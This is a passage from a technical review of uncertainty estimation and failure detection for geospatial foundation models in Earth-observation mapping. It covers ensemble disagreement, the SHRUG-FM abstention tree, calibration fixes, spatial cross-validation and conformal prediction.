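Separating ambiguity from disagreement is less reliable in practice than in theory. An overconfident head has too little entropy in its own predictions, so ambiguity can look like disagreement. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) do not try to separate the two in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* because earlier work found it difficult. The burn-scar results suggest that the choice between entropy and mutual information may matter little for that task. In the 2025 version of SHRUG-FM, entropy had an AURC of 0.344 and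 mutual information 0.346. At half coverage, the maps kept using each score differed by only one or two failures.

### From pixels to one score per scene

These scores describe pixels, but an analyst usually has to accept or reject a whole map. Averaging over the whole image buries small events. If a burn covers 1% of an image and has a mutual information of 0.3, while the rest has 0.002, the average is only 0.005. SHRUG-FM therefore averages over the predicted event:

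scene score = average pixel score where the mean probability of the event is at least t

With t = 0.5, this is the area that the map marks as burnt, and the small burn gets a score of 0.3. If the model wrongly predicts no burn at all, there is no area to average, and the software has to fill in a value. If that value is zero, the map that missed the burn ranks as the most trustworthy in the collection. In 2025, the researchers found that their disagreement flag missed a group of bad maps with no predicted burn.

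The heads may have disagreed strongly about such a burn. Suppose two of ten heads give each of its pixels a probability of 0.9 and the other eight give 0.025. The mean is 0.2, so the map shows no burn, but mutual information is high at every pixel, at 0.49. The averaging rule excludes these pixels. Lowering t to 0.1 would include them.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues therefore tried thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.05. Their 2026 detector uses mutual information with a threshold of 0.1 for burn scars and 0.05 for floods and landslides. A low threshold can include a wide fringe of ordinary land, which dilutes the score. It also fails if every head assigns the event a near-zero probability, as the radar network of Nisfer and colleagues did for some of the water in its calibration images. A user could instead average the most uncertain 1% of pixels, since that set is never empty, but the score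 would still be low if the heads all confidently missed the event.

These scores are still useful. A small model that used only average entropy and mutual information ranked the maps with an AURC of 0.14 for burn scars, 0.10 for floods and 0.41 for landslides, compared with about 0.33, 0.21 and 0.53 for random ordering.

### Blind spots that every head shares

Heads on a frozen encoder all receive the same embedding. If the encoder gives brown floodwater and wet soil the same embedding, each head makes the same prediction for both, so the heads disagree no more about the floodwater than about the soil. Heads that have learned to classify wet soil as land will then agree that the flood is land, however many heads there are.

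Comparing heads can help detect an unusual embedding, even when a single head is confident. In the earlier two-number example, a head gave (3, 50) a confidence of 0.95, although the second number stayed between −1 and 1 in training. Suppose two heads give that number weights of 0.1 and −0.1. On the training data, this changes their scores by at most 0.1, so both fit well. At (3, 50), it changes their scores by 5 in opposite directions, so their probabilities for water become 0.9997 and 0.12, a disagreement that flags the scene.

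But the heads can only disagree if their weights differ. Training usually penalises large weights, which pulls both of these small weights towards zero. A linear head with such a penalty also has only one best set of weights, so heads trained for long enough from different starting points end up nearly identical. Bootstrapping gives each head different data to fit, and larger decoders can settle on different solutions.

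Using several encoders would avoid the shared embedding, but the models would still share labels. If none of the labelled floods is in a town, neither a head on Prithvi nor one on TerraMind will have been trained on urban flooding. Farajpoor and Narimani argue more generally that agreement does not establish correctness when models share inputs, labels or structural biases.

Neighbouring pixels are alike, so drawing bootstrap samples pixel by pixel gives every head nearly the same information. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* notes that this makes the spread between models too narrow. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend resampling whole events or river basins instead. With ten training floods, as in the Bolivia test, each head would miss three or four on average, and the spread between heads would show how much the predictions depend on which floods were used for training.

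### Trying to repair confidence under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested three ways to correct the overconfidence they had found on damaged images, all on the classification datasets with frozen encoders.

The first was temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a number T before softmax. With T = 2, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top class's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74, but the predicted class stays the same. The researchers chose T using 400 clean images, because users seldom have labelled images of the cloud conditions they will encounter. Calibration error on the clean images was small, so the chosen T could do little to correct the much larger error on cloudy ones. Under cloud of severity 3, the average ECE of the GFMs was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it.

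That average combines decreases and increases. Prithvi's ECE fell by about 0.07, while the ECE of Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated encoder under cloud, rose from 0.09 to about 0.16. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, in which case fitting T to them would have raised its confidence on cloudy images too.

Their second method was an ensemble of five linear heads, which helped some encoders a good deal:

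| Encoder | Severity 3, one head | Severity 3, five heads | Severity 5, one head | Severity 5, five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger OlmoEarth | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Clay | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| TerraMind | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Prithvi | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Across all eight geospatial foundation models, ensembles lowered expected calibration error by about 0.04 at severity 3, to roughly 0.36, and by about 0.06 at severity 5, to roughly 0.50. For Prithvi, they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. They hardly changed the calibration of the general encoders.

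Some of the improvement may not come from averaging, because the researchers trained the ensemble's heads with a different optimiser from the single head. A fair test would compare the ensemble with one of its own members. They also measured only whether the averaged probabilities were calibrated. Mutual information might still identify cloudy images or wrong answers when the average is overconfident, but they did not test this.

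The third method replaced the linear head with a Gaussian process. This keeps a whole distribution of possible functions, so each class score has a mean m and a variance v. For two classes, a standard approximation gives

probability ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

If the weight on the second number in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the score at (3, 50) has a mean of 3 and a variance of 25, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.71. At (3, 1), the variance is 0.01 and the probability stays at 0.95.

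Under heavy cloud, the Gaussian-process head was about half as overconfident as the linear head, with similar accuracy. On clean images, its ECE was worse, at 0.108 compared with 0.036 for the linear head. It was also harder to train, and the researchers simplified it after their first version gave unstable results. By a rough weighting of the two errors, the Gaussian-process head is better overall only if more than about a fifth of the images are heavily clouded. A user who can detect heavy cloud could use it for those images alone, but accuracy on them is 0.15, so it would be simpler to discard them.

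### Better maps, but little better at finding errors

Rey and colleagues used two datasets to compare methods for estimating uncertainty in maps. PASTIS has 2,433 image sequences of French farmland with 18 crop classes, and ForTy has about 200,000 images of forest types around the world. They tested ordinary supervised networks, so the results apply only indirectly to heads on a geospatial foundation model.

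Ensembles of five models made the most accurate maps. With a transformer, mean IoU rose from 64.8% to 66.2% on PASTIS and from 66.0% to 68.5% on ForTy. But the ensembles were no better than a single model at identifying misclassified pixels. The best score for this was one minus the highest class probability, followed by entropy, while the variance between ensemble members did poorly. Architecture mattered more than uncertainty method, and the transformer did much better than the two convolutional networks on PASTIS.

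Variance may have performed poorly because the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. Many errors in these images are probably at ambiguous pixels, like those in the first row of the entropy table. All ensemble members are unsure about such pixels, so they do not disagree. An unfamiliar scene should produce more disagreement, but this experiment did not test new regions.

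Rey and colleagues added noise to parts of the images and checked whether uncertainty was higher there. Entropy was better than the highest probability at identifying noisy pixels, though it was worse at identifying errors. Ensembles detected noise best on PASTIS but worst on ForTy. Detection worked only when the noise was much stronger than any in training. At a noise level of 0.25, the single transformer's IoU on PASTIS fell to 59.8%, and training with the same noise brought it back to 64.3%. However, once a model had adapted to a level of noise, its uncertainty could no longer be used to detect that noise. Training on hazy images may likewise make a flood-mapping model more accurate under haze but worse at detecting it, which is usually a worthwhile tradeoff for a user who wants correct maps.

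A stochastic segmentation network is a smaller alternative to an ensemble. It adds random variation to the class scores just before softmax, with nearby pixels varying together, so each sample is a plausible map. Storing the relation between every pair of scores in a PASTIS image would take about 87 billion numbers, so the network uses a compressed form. With the transformer, it needed 1% more parameters than a single model, while the ensemble needed five times as many. The network's accuracy fell between the two. Disagreement between its sampled maps was also a weak guide to errors.

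All the methods worked better on whole images. An image's average uncertainty was strongly related to its IoU, even though the same scores often missed individual wrong pixels. This is encouraging for a system that passes whole scenes to an analyst, but every pixel in these datasets belongs to a crop or land-cover class, so the empty-event problem does not arise.

### Uncertainty learned in pretraining

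Kondylatos and colleagues skip the extra heads altogether. Their small network, described earlier, reads the frozen embedding and predicts how large the classifier's loss will be. Losses on different tasks have different scales, so the network learns only to rank images. For each pair in training, its own loss is

max(0, 0.1 − (score of the harder image − score of the easier image))

If the harder image scores 0.50 and the easier one 0.45, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.1. The developer trains this network once, and users can apply it to new images without labels.

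The researchers tested the scores by checking whether images with low scores had a nearest neighbour with the same labels, using a measure on which guessing gets 0.5. On European images like those in training, the scores reached only 0.61 to 0.66 by the strictest definition of matching labels. Scores learned from satellite or aerial images were still better than guessing by nearly every definition on images of Chile, New Zealand and marine debris. Scores learned from ImageNet did worse than guessing. The ImageNet encoders' embeddings still matched labels about as well as the others, so only the uncertainty network had failed to transfer to satellite images.

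They then discarded the images with the highest scores and measured the loss of separately trained models on the rest. The loss generally fell, except on FLAIR, a set of French aerial photographs. The FLAIR scores followed the worst pixel in each image instead of the average pixel, so a high image score can come from a small problem area in an otherwise good map. The researchers also scored each patch of 16 × 16 pixels. These scores were higher over snow and cloud but did not always match the errors.

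The results for cloud were more promising. The developers of BigEarthNet, the European dataset, had removed images with heavy cloud, shadow or snow. A network trained only on FLAIR scored those rejected images higher than the clean ones with all four encoder sizes. The scores may therefore warn about cloud when softmax confidence stays high, but the two studies used different encoders and nobody has compared the signals on the same images.

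Like an ensemble of heads, the method uses only the embedding, so it misses anything the embedding leaves out. It may also be harder to apply to a typical GFM. The encoders here were trained to classify labelled images, so their loss measured classification error. With masked reconstruction, the loss measures how hard the missing pixels are to fill in, so a dense city could score as more uncertain than a faint burn that the head will miss.

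### Evidence from new regions

Few studies test these signals in new regions. In Farajpoor and Narimani's audit, 25 of the 137 studies held out a region for their main test. Among the ten that fine-tuned a geospatial foundation model, two held out a region, four held out an event and none held out a sensor. Only 16 of the 137 studies estimated uncertainty, so at most 16 could have checked whether those estimates stay reliable in a new region.

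In the Bolivia flood, a single Prithvi model's entropy already separated wrong pixels from correct ones well, which left an ensemble little to improve at the pixel level. This suggests that an ensemble might help more with whole lakes or burns that one head confidently misses.

The wildfire experiments of Stark and colleagues suggest that training one head per fire would give a more varied ensemble than bootstrapping heads from a single fire. Heads trained on different fires relied on almost unrelated features of the embedding, while bootstrapped heads from one fire would probably agree even when they were wrong. A user could treat disagreement between the per-fire heads as a warning that the learned rule depends on the place. For the prediction itself, however, pooling training data from several fires is safer. In a test of transfer to a later fire near Athens, training on the nearby fire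 and the remote ones together gave the best result with both TESSERA and AlphaEarth.

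## Combining the signals and deciding when to abstain

Each kind of signal misses some cases, so SHRUG-FM combines physical attributes, embedding distances and ensemble uncertainty. In the 2026 version, a small decision tree learns from labelled scenes which signals go with failed maps, and the system abstains where failure looks likely. This works well on burn scars, but on two of the three tasks, a tree that uses only ensemble uncertainty does better than one that can use all three kinds of signal.

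*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* notes that it is hard to decide where to estimate a GFM's uncertainty, because the encoder and the head are separate. SHRUG-FM avoids this choice by measuring a signal at each stage and using a decision tree to determine which signals matter.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The tree needs examples of failed maps, which requires a definition of failure. SHRUG-FM counts a map as failed if its F1 is below 0.6 for burn scars and floods, or below 0.5 for landslides. These cut-offs are fairly lenient. A map that finds 60% of a burn passes with an F1 of 0.6 even though 40% of the area it marks is unburned. Since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), the cut-offs correspond to an IoU of about 0.43 and 0.33.

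In a talk about the system, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues say that the definition of a bad map should depend on the task and on who will use the map. Their examples include damage assessment, reforestation and media reports. A newspaper graphic may need only the rough outline of a fire. A user with stricter needs has to mark the maps again and retrain the tree, because the signals that predict very bad maps may not predict slightly bad ones.

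F1 also doesn't work for scenes without an event. When nothing has burnt, F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) if the map shows no burn, and 0 if the map marks even one pixel as burnt. Someone who screens mostly unburnt land needs another rule for those scenes, such as a limit on the area wrongly marked as burnt.

SHRUG-FM accepts or rejects whole scenes, so one bad corner can make it reject an otherwise good map. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out that a system could instead abstain on patches or single pixels, but that pixel-level abstention leaves a fragmented map that may be impractical for a person to review.

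### Building the tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled scenes and mark each map as a failure or a success.
2. Compute the signals for each scene: physical attributes, density of pretraining locations, normalised distance, NCDD, average entropy and mutual information.
3. Drop physical attributes that are highly correlated with one another.
4. Prune the remaining signals by *recursive feature elimination*. This trains a tree, removes the signal that contributed least, and repeats. Cross-validation shows how many signals to keep.
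5. Tune the tree's settings by cross-validation, train a final tree on the training and validation scenes together, and evaluate it on the test scenes.

A decision tree splits the scenes in two at a threshold on one signal, then splits the resulting groups again. It usually picks the split that leaves the groups as pure as possible, with purity measured by

Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of failures in a group. Suppose 33 of 100 maps fail, which gives an impurity of 0.44. A threshold on NCDD separates 20 scenes with 15 failures from 80 scenes with 18. The two groups have impurities of 0.38 and 0.35, or 0.35 on average weighted by size, so the split helps. SHRUG-FM allows at most three splits in a row, so a tree has no more than eight final groups, called leaves, and an analyst can read it in a few seconds.

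A tree trained on real failures has an advantage over a warning threshold set by hand, because it also learns whether high or low values of a signal predict failure. In the 2025 version, the researchers measured how far each image's raw pixels (652,288 numbers per image) were from clusters of pretraining images. Discarding the half of the burn-scar scenes farthest from those clusters left 78 failures among the 131 or 132 scenes kept. If about a third of all maps failed, as in the 2026 version, the discarded half contained only about nine failures, so keeping that half instead would have avoided most of the failures on those scenes.

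A tree can also flag a scene for either of two reasons, which some simpler formulas can't do. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* describes a pixel score that multiplies uncertainty by one minus confidence. A pixel with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.225 at a confidence of 0.55 but only 0.005 at 0.99. The score is high only when uncertainty is high and confidence is low, so it misses confident errors, which are the ones GFMs make on damaged images.

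Step 5 carries a risk for anyone copying the procedure, because the tree may be trained on scenes that also trained the heads. The burn-scar dataset has 804 images, with 485 for training the heads, 56 for validation and 263 for testing. If the tree used the same splits, 485 of its 541 training scenes had also trained the heads. Heads tend to map their training scenes better and disagree less about them, so the tree would learn from unusually few failures and its thresholds might not suit new scenes. This would not inflate the test results, since the test scenes were separate, but it could make them worse than necessary. It is safer to split the labelled scenes into folds and train the tree only on maps from heads that were not trained on the scene being mapped.

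### The burn-scar tree

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues publish one example tree for burn scars. It has only two splits:

| NCDD | Mutual information | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14,785 or less | Not used | Failure |
| More than 14,785 | 0.36 or less | Success |
| More than 14,785 | More than 0.36 | Failure |

The first split rejects scenes whose embedding does not clearly belong to one cluster of pretraining images. The second rejects scenes that clearly belong to a cluster if the ten decoders disagree on them. A burn in a familiar type of forest still goes to an analyst if the decoders outline it very differently.

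The thresholds would be of little use with another encoder, or even with another way of scaling the embeddings. NCDD adds up 63 gaps between distances, so a threshold of 14,785 corresponds to an average gap of about 235. That would be enormous if the distances were in units of cluster spread, so the tree probably uses raw or squared distances, possibly because the clustering software, Faiss, returns squared distances by default.

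The mutual information threshold is easier to interpret. The paper's entropy formula uses "log" without a base, which usually means the natural logarithm, so the threshold of 0.36 is about 0.52 in the base-2 units used earlier. Five decoders at a probability of 0.9 and five at 0.1 would give a slightly higher value. The score is an average over the possible burn, so the decoders have to disagree strongly over much of it before the tree rejects the scene.

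This tree is not typical. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times with different random seeds and counted how often each signal remained after pruning. For burn scars, mutual information remained in every run, average entropy in 90%, location density in 53%, and NCDD, the first split in the example, in only 30%. For floods, every run chose the same three signals. The researchers' description of the procedure as having minimal sensitivity to the seed is therefore true for floods but not for burn scars.

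### How many failures it removes

The tree ranks scenes by the share of failures among the training scenes in the same leaf. On the test scenes, it gave these results:

| | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenes | 263 | 1,936 | 68 |
| Share of maps that fail | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| AURC | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.392 |
| Relative AURC (0 perfect, 1 random) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

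On all three tasks, the tree's AURC is well below the share of maps that fail, so the tree beats discarding maps at random. The last row, which adjusts approximately for the different failure rates, shows that the floods' AURC is low partly because fewer flood maps fail.

For burn scars, the gain is large enough to matter in practice. About 87 of the 263 maps fail. If a user keeps half of the scenes at random, about 43 of the maps kept are failures. If the tree chooses which half to keep, about 12 are failures. The rejected half contains about 75 failures and 57 good maps, so an analyst who checks it will find a failure in more than half of the scenes.

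The landslide result is much less certain. Random orderings of 68 scenes would give AURCs with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the tree's 0.392 is a little over two standard deviations better than chance. The flood test set has 1,936 scenes, but WorldFloods contains only 509 full satellite images, so most of the scenes must be pieces cut from the same images, and the effective sample size is much smaller than 1,936.

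At some levels of coverage, a single signal leaves fewer failures than the tree. One likely cause is that the tree has few leaves. Suppose 50 of 100 scenes fall in a leaf with 6% failures, 30 in a leaf with 50% and 20 in a leaf with 75%. A user who wants to keep 65 scenes must take the first 50 and then 15 of the next 30, but the tree gives all 30 the same failure rate. Mutual information takes a different value for nearly every scene, so it can still rank those 30.

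### Which signals do the work

The paper's most informative experiment is an ablation in which Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues withheld some of the signals and repeated the whole procedure. In the table, "uncertainty" means average entropy and mutual information, "embedding" means normalised distance and NCDD, and "input" means the physical attributes and location density. The figures are AURCs, so lower is better.

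| Signals available to the tree | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and embedding | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| All three | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Uncertainty and input | 0.173 | 0.114 | 0.423 |
| Embedding only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Embedding and input | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.499 |
| Input only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |
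| Random discarding | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Uncertainty contributes the most on every task. Without it, the flood tree is no better than random discarding and the landslide tree is barely better. On burn scars and floods, uncertainty alone beats the full set of signals.

Embedding distances help with burn scars and landslides, where adding them lowers the AURC whatever other signals the tree has. For landslides, though, the differences are small compared with the noise in 68 scenes. The distances don't help with floods. A tree with only the two distances has an AUROC of 0.495 for telling failed flood maps from good ones, which is no better than chance, and the pruning step discarded both distances in all 30 runs.

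That is hard to reconcile with Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues' own 2026 conference summary, where they report that high OOD scores consistently coincide with worse performance. The way they first looked for the link may partly explain the conflict. In the 2025 version, they sorted the burn-scar scenes into ten groups by a physical attribute such as elevation, then compared each group's average NCDD with its average F1, and the averages lay close to a straight line. But averaging removes most of the variation between scenes, so a signal can follow the group averages closely and still be poor at identifying individual bad maps.

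The same problem has appeared in studies of crops. *Drift ≠ Error* measured three kinds of distance for agricultural foundation models, comparing the normal 2022 growing season with the unusual 2021 season. The distances gave early warning that the season was different, but the models predicted some unfamiliar samples accurately and made large errors on some familiar ones.

### Why terrain and location made the tree worse

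Three pairs of rows in the ablation differ only in whether the tree could use the input signals. Across three tasks, adding these signals raised the AURC in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, for floods, it fell from 0.210 to 0.207, but both trees did no better than chance. The comparisons are not independent because they share test scenes, but the table gives no evidence that terrain or location helps.

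The researchers call this the "Input Paradox". They reply that the physical attributes make failures interpretable, and that small samples make it hard for a tree to learn from those attributes reliably. Both points are reasonable, because an analyst can do more with "low ground beside a large river" than with a mutual information of 0.4, and with only a few hundred labelled scenes, some attribute will usually separate the training failures well by chance.

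Neither point requires the attributes to be in the tree, though. The 2025 version already had a dashboard that showed each map beside its reliability scores. A user could base the decision to abstain on uncertainty and embedding distance, and display the terrain percentiles next to the decision as a possible explanation.

The flood results suggest that, besides the small samples, information may have leaked between the training and validation folds. Pruning kept location density in all 30 runs, yet removing the input signals improved the test result. All pieces of one satellite image have nearly the same density of pretraining locations, and the researchers used ordinary k-fold cross-validation for floods, which can put pieces of the same image in both folds. If one flood was hard to map, a tree could learn to recognise its pieces by their location density and do well in validation without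 learning anything about new floods. Keeping all the pieces of an event in one fold would test this explanation.

For burn scars, the AURC of the full set had a spread of 0.044 between runs, compared with 0.011 without the input signals. About half of the runs retained density, so those are probably the ones that performed badly.

The physical attributes may also describe too large an area. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* recommends relying on Prithvi-EO-2.0 for river floods over open ground but not using it alone for flash floods or cyclones among trees or buildings. This is in effect an abstention rule based on two signals, land cover and flood type. SHRUG-FM's list of attributes includes forest and urban cover, but averages them over a river basin. A basin that is 5% urban therefore gets the same value whether the flood is in the town or in the surrounding fields.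 Measuring land cover only where at least one decoder predicts water would be closer to what the Prithvi study measured. SHRUG-FM's list omits flood type, although a user responding to a disaster normally knows it.

Combining uncertainty with embedding distance is a sensible starting point, but the ablation does not prove that this pair is the best in general. Picking it because it has the lowest AURCs in the table means choosing a method by its test results, and its AURC on burn scars is only 0.008 lower than that of uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone is a good baseline for more complicated systems.

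### Setting the abstention rule

After ranking scenes by risk, a team still has to decide how many to reject. One approach is to fix the coverage. If the team can check 40 maps a day and receives 100, it passes the 40 riskiest to its analysts and uses the other 60. The team can always handle the workload, but the risk among the 60 rises on days when most scenes are difficult.

The alternative is to fix the acceptable risk of each map. If a reviewer always corrects a bad map, it pays to abstain when

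chance of failure × cost of using a bad map > cost of a review

If avoiding one bad map is worth five reviews, the system should abstain whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. In the earlier example, where the leaves have failure rates of 6%, 50% and 75%, it would use the 50 maps in the first leaf and send the rest for review. It would make the same choices if avoiding a bad map were worth anywhere from 2 to about 17 reviews, so a rough estimate is often good enough with a small tree.

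A system can also issue a warning instead of abstaining. According to ESA Φ-lab's *SHRUG-FM wins ‘Best Paper Award’ at the EarthVision 2026 workshop* (2026), SHRUG-FM is meant to give a prediction, raise a warning, or "shrug" and give no answer. With the same three leaves, the 50% leaf could produce a map with a warning and the 75% leaf no map. A warning is useful only if someone reads it, so warnings suit a system whose maps are reviewed by an analyst better than one that sends out alerts automatically.

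The cost rule depends on the failure shares in the leaves being accurate for new scenes. Lehmann and colleagues observe that SHRUG-FM's evaluation covers abstention and risk but not calibration. If 6% of the training maps in a leaf failed, 15% might fail in another country, and the ranking could still look good. If using a bad map cost ten times as much as a review, the rule would accept maps that it should reject. Labelling a few dozen accepted scenes from the new area would reveal an error of that size, but not a small one.

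### One encoder and familiar datasets

The tree learned from labelled scenes in the same three datasets that supplied the test scenes. The results therefore show that it can find failures among scenes much like its training scenes, which is easier than OOD detection in the field. A tree trained to recognise failed maps of American burns might miss failures in Portugal, and nobody has tested this tree on a held-out region.

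The results also come from one small encoder, pretrained by contrastive learning. In 2025, the researchers trained ensembles on two similar encoders. The burn-scar maps had F1 scores of 0.85 with masked reconstruction and 0.83 with self-distillation, compared with 0.85 for the contrastive encoder. But that comparison covers only the maps. NCDD relies on embeddings that form separate clusters, so the first split in the burn-scar tree may not work on a reconstruction model such as Prithvi. Mutual information should be easier to transfer, because it needs only predictions from several heads.

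In 2025, the researchers planned to test Prithvi and TerraMind next. Their March 2026 conference summary still lists other foundation models as future work.

A follow-up project called MoEarths is building a system that combines several GFMs and uses SHRUG-FM's signals to decide how much weight each one gets (Scan, 2026). For a tropical forest under heavy cloud, the optical models should produce a high OOD signal and the system should shift weight to the radar models. Halfway through its eight-week sprint in 2026, the team was building its first version from Copernicus-FM, TESSERA and DINOv2 (a general vision model), with datasets on land cover, floods and forest biomass. Scan, a company that supports the research programme behind SHRUG-FM, calls the early findings promising but gives no figures.

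Switching to another model could give usable predictions for scenes on which SHRUG-FM would abstain, but it requires scores that are comparable between models. If one encoder gives an NCDD of 14,785 and another gives 300, those values do not show which model is more likely to fail. The team would first have to use labelled scenes to convert each model's signals into a probability of failure, and then check that those probabilities are still accurate for cloudy scenes.

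## Testing the detector and acting on what it flags

A detector can fail in a new region for the same reasons as the model it checks, because its threshold was set using labelled scenes from other regions. Users therefore need to test the detector on regions not used to build it, and to decide beforehand what to do with the scenes it flags. Even if the detector's error rates are the same everywhere, it will miss many more failures per scene checked in regions where the model often fails.

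### Holding out whole regions

The test needs labelled scenes from several regions, with all images of one event in the same region. It has five steps:

1. Choose one region as the test region and set it aside.
2. Train the task heads on some of the other regions.
3. Run the heads on the remaining regions, mark which maps failed, and use those maps to train the detector and set its threshold. The threshold might be the one that catches 80% of the failures.
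4. Without changing anything, run the heads and the detector on the test region. Count the failed maps that the detector missed and the good maps that it flagged.
5. Repeat with each region as the test region.

The results table needs one row per region, showing the share of failed maps the detector missed and the share of good maps it flagged. It also needs the number of maps behind each percentage, because small samples give imprecise rates. If a region has 20 failed maps and the detector catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so a difference of 15 points between two such regions could easily be due to chance.

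Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues did not report SHRUG-FM's errors by region, but two of their datasets would allow a regional test. WorldFloods covers floods around the world, and the landslide data covers 28 events, but it has only 334 image patches, or about 12 per event. The burn-scar data could be used to test on a held-out state, but not on another country. For scene classification, a user could start from the DSGR dataset of Al-Emadi and colleagues, which supports training on one or more regions and testing on others.

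This procedure keeps the test region out of the training data for the heads and the detector, but the encoder's pretraining data may include it. A user worried about gaps in the pretraining data should include test regions with few pretraining images.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

People who map forests and soils disagree about whether to hold out regions at all. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for holding them out in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They trained and tested a random forest to predict forest biomass in central Africa from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees.

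The model had an R² of 0.53 when a random tenth of the 1-kilometre squares was held out at a time. When the squares were grouped into 44 spatial clusters and whole clusters were held out, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere. R² was close to zero when no training square was within 100 km of the test square. A model given only the coordinates did about as well as the full model, which suggests that the full model was mostly filling in values from nearby plots.

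Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as an average over every place on it, including those close to training data. Spatial cross-validation tests only places far from the training data, so it overstates the average error. They recommend a probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate even when neighbouring places are alike.

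To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 training points in each of three ways and repeated each draw 500 times. Random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread over the whole area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three cases.

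Wadoux and colleagues estimate the average error of a map whose training data comes from the same area, while the spatial tests of Ploton and colleagues measure the error in places far from any training data. The African inventory plots also lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and random cross-validation was too optimistic for plots clustered this way in the Amazon simulation. For the African map as a whole, 0.53 is therefore probably too high and 0.14 too low.

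Holding out regions is the right way to test a detector that will run in a new country, because it measures error far from the training data. If the labels already cover that country, labeling a random sample of its scenes is better.

Many projects fall between these cases. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes matching the test to the prediction task. Its method compares the distance from each training point to its nearest training neighbour with the distance from each place to be mapped to its nearest training point. Suppose the first set of distances is 5, 10 and 15 km and the second is 100, 200 and 300 km. The average gap between the sorted distances (the Wasserstein distance) is about 190 km, so a random split would make the test far too easy. The method chooses folds that bring the two sets of distances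 closer together. The CAST software includes it, along with an earlier version that leaves out one point at a time, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* describes.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which the model had to map a separate region. Matched folds gave reliable estimates in the other cases, but in the separate region every form of cross-validation overestimated the model's performance. A regional hold-out test may overestimate a detector's performance for the same reason, since a new region can differ from the known regions more than those regions differ from each other.

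### The same detector in two regions

Suppose that, in every region, a detector catches 80% of failed maps and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. Maps fail for 10% of scenes in one region and 50% in another.

| | 10% failures | 50% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed maps flagged | 800 | 4,000 |
| Good maps flagged | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| All maps flagged | 2,600 | 5,000 |
| Failed maps accepted | 200 | 1,000 |
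| Good maps accepted | 7,200 | 4,000 |
| Risk among accepted maps | 2.7% | 20% |

The second region gets fewer maps, and they are more than seven times as likely to be wrong as the first region's. The detector lets through 20% of failures and 80% of good maps, so it divides the odds of failure by four. In the first region, the odds fall from 1 failure per 9 good maps to 1 per 36. In the second, they fall from 1 failure per good map to 1 per 4. To bring the second region's risk down to the first region's 2.7% at the same false alarm rate, the detector would have to catch 98% of failures.

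A fixed detector leaves the most risk in regions with little training data, because failures are often more common there. A single figure for the detector's performance, even an accurate one, doesn't show this.

The error rates may also change. If the detector catches only 60% of failures in the second region and flags 40% of good maps, it flags 3,000 failed maps and 2,000 good ones. The risk among accepted maps is now 40%, but the total number of flags is still 5,000, so detecting the change requires labels from the region.

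### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. In its usual form, the model outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Papers call this share "coverage", but it is different from the share of scenes a system accepts.

The user first needs n labelled scenes that the model has not trained on, called the calibration set. Each gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true label. The threshold is

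q = the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 scenes and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new scene includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A scene with probabilities of 0.50 for farmland, 0.35 for grassland and 0.15 for forest gets the set "farmland or grassland". A system could accept scenes whose set has one label and pass the rest to an analyst.

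The guarantee holds because a new scene from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This is true even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor model produces large sets.

A user can set a detector's threshold with the same reasoning. Suppose the user has 19 failed maps and flags every scene whose risk score is at or above the fourth-lowest score among them. A new failed map from the same source then has a 20% chance of going unflagged. This rule does not limit the rate of false alarms.

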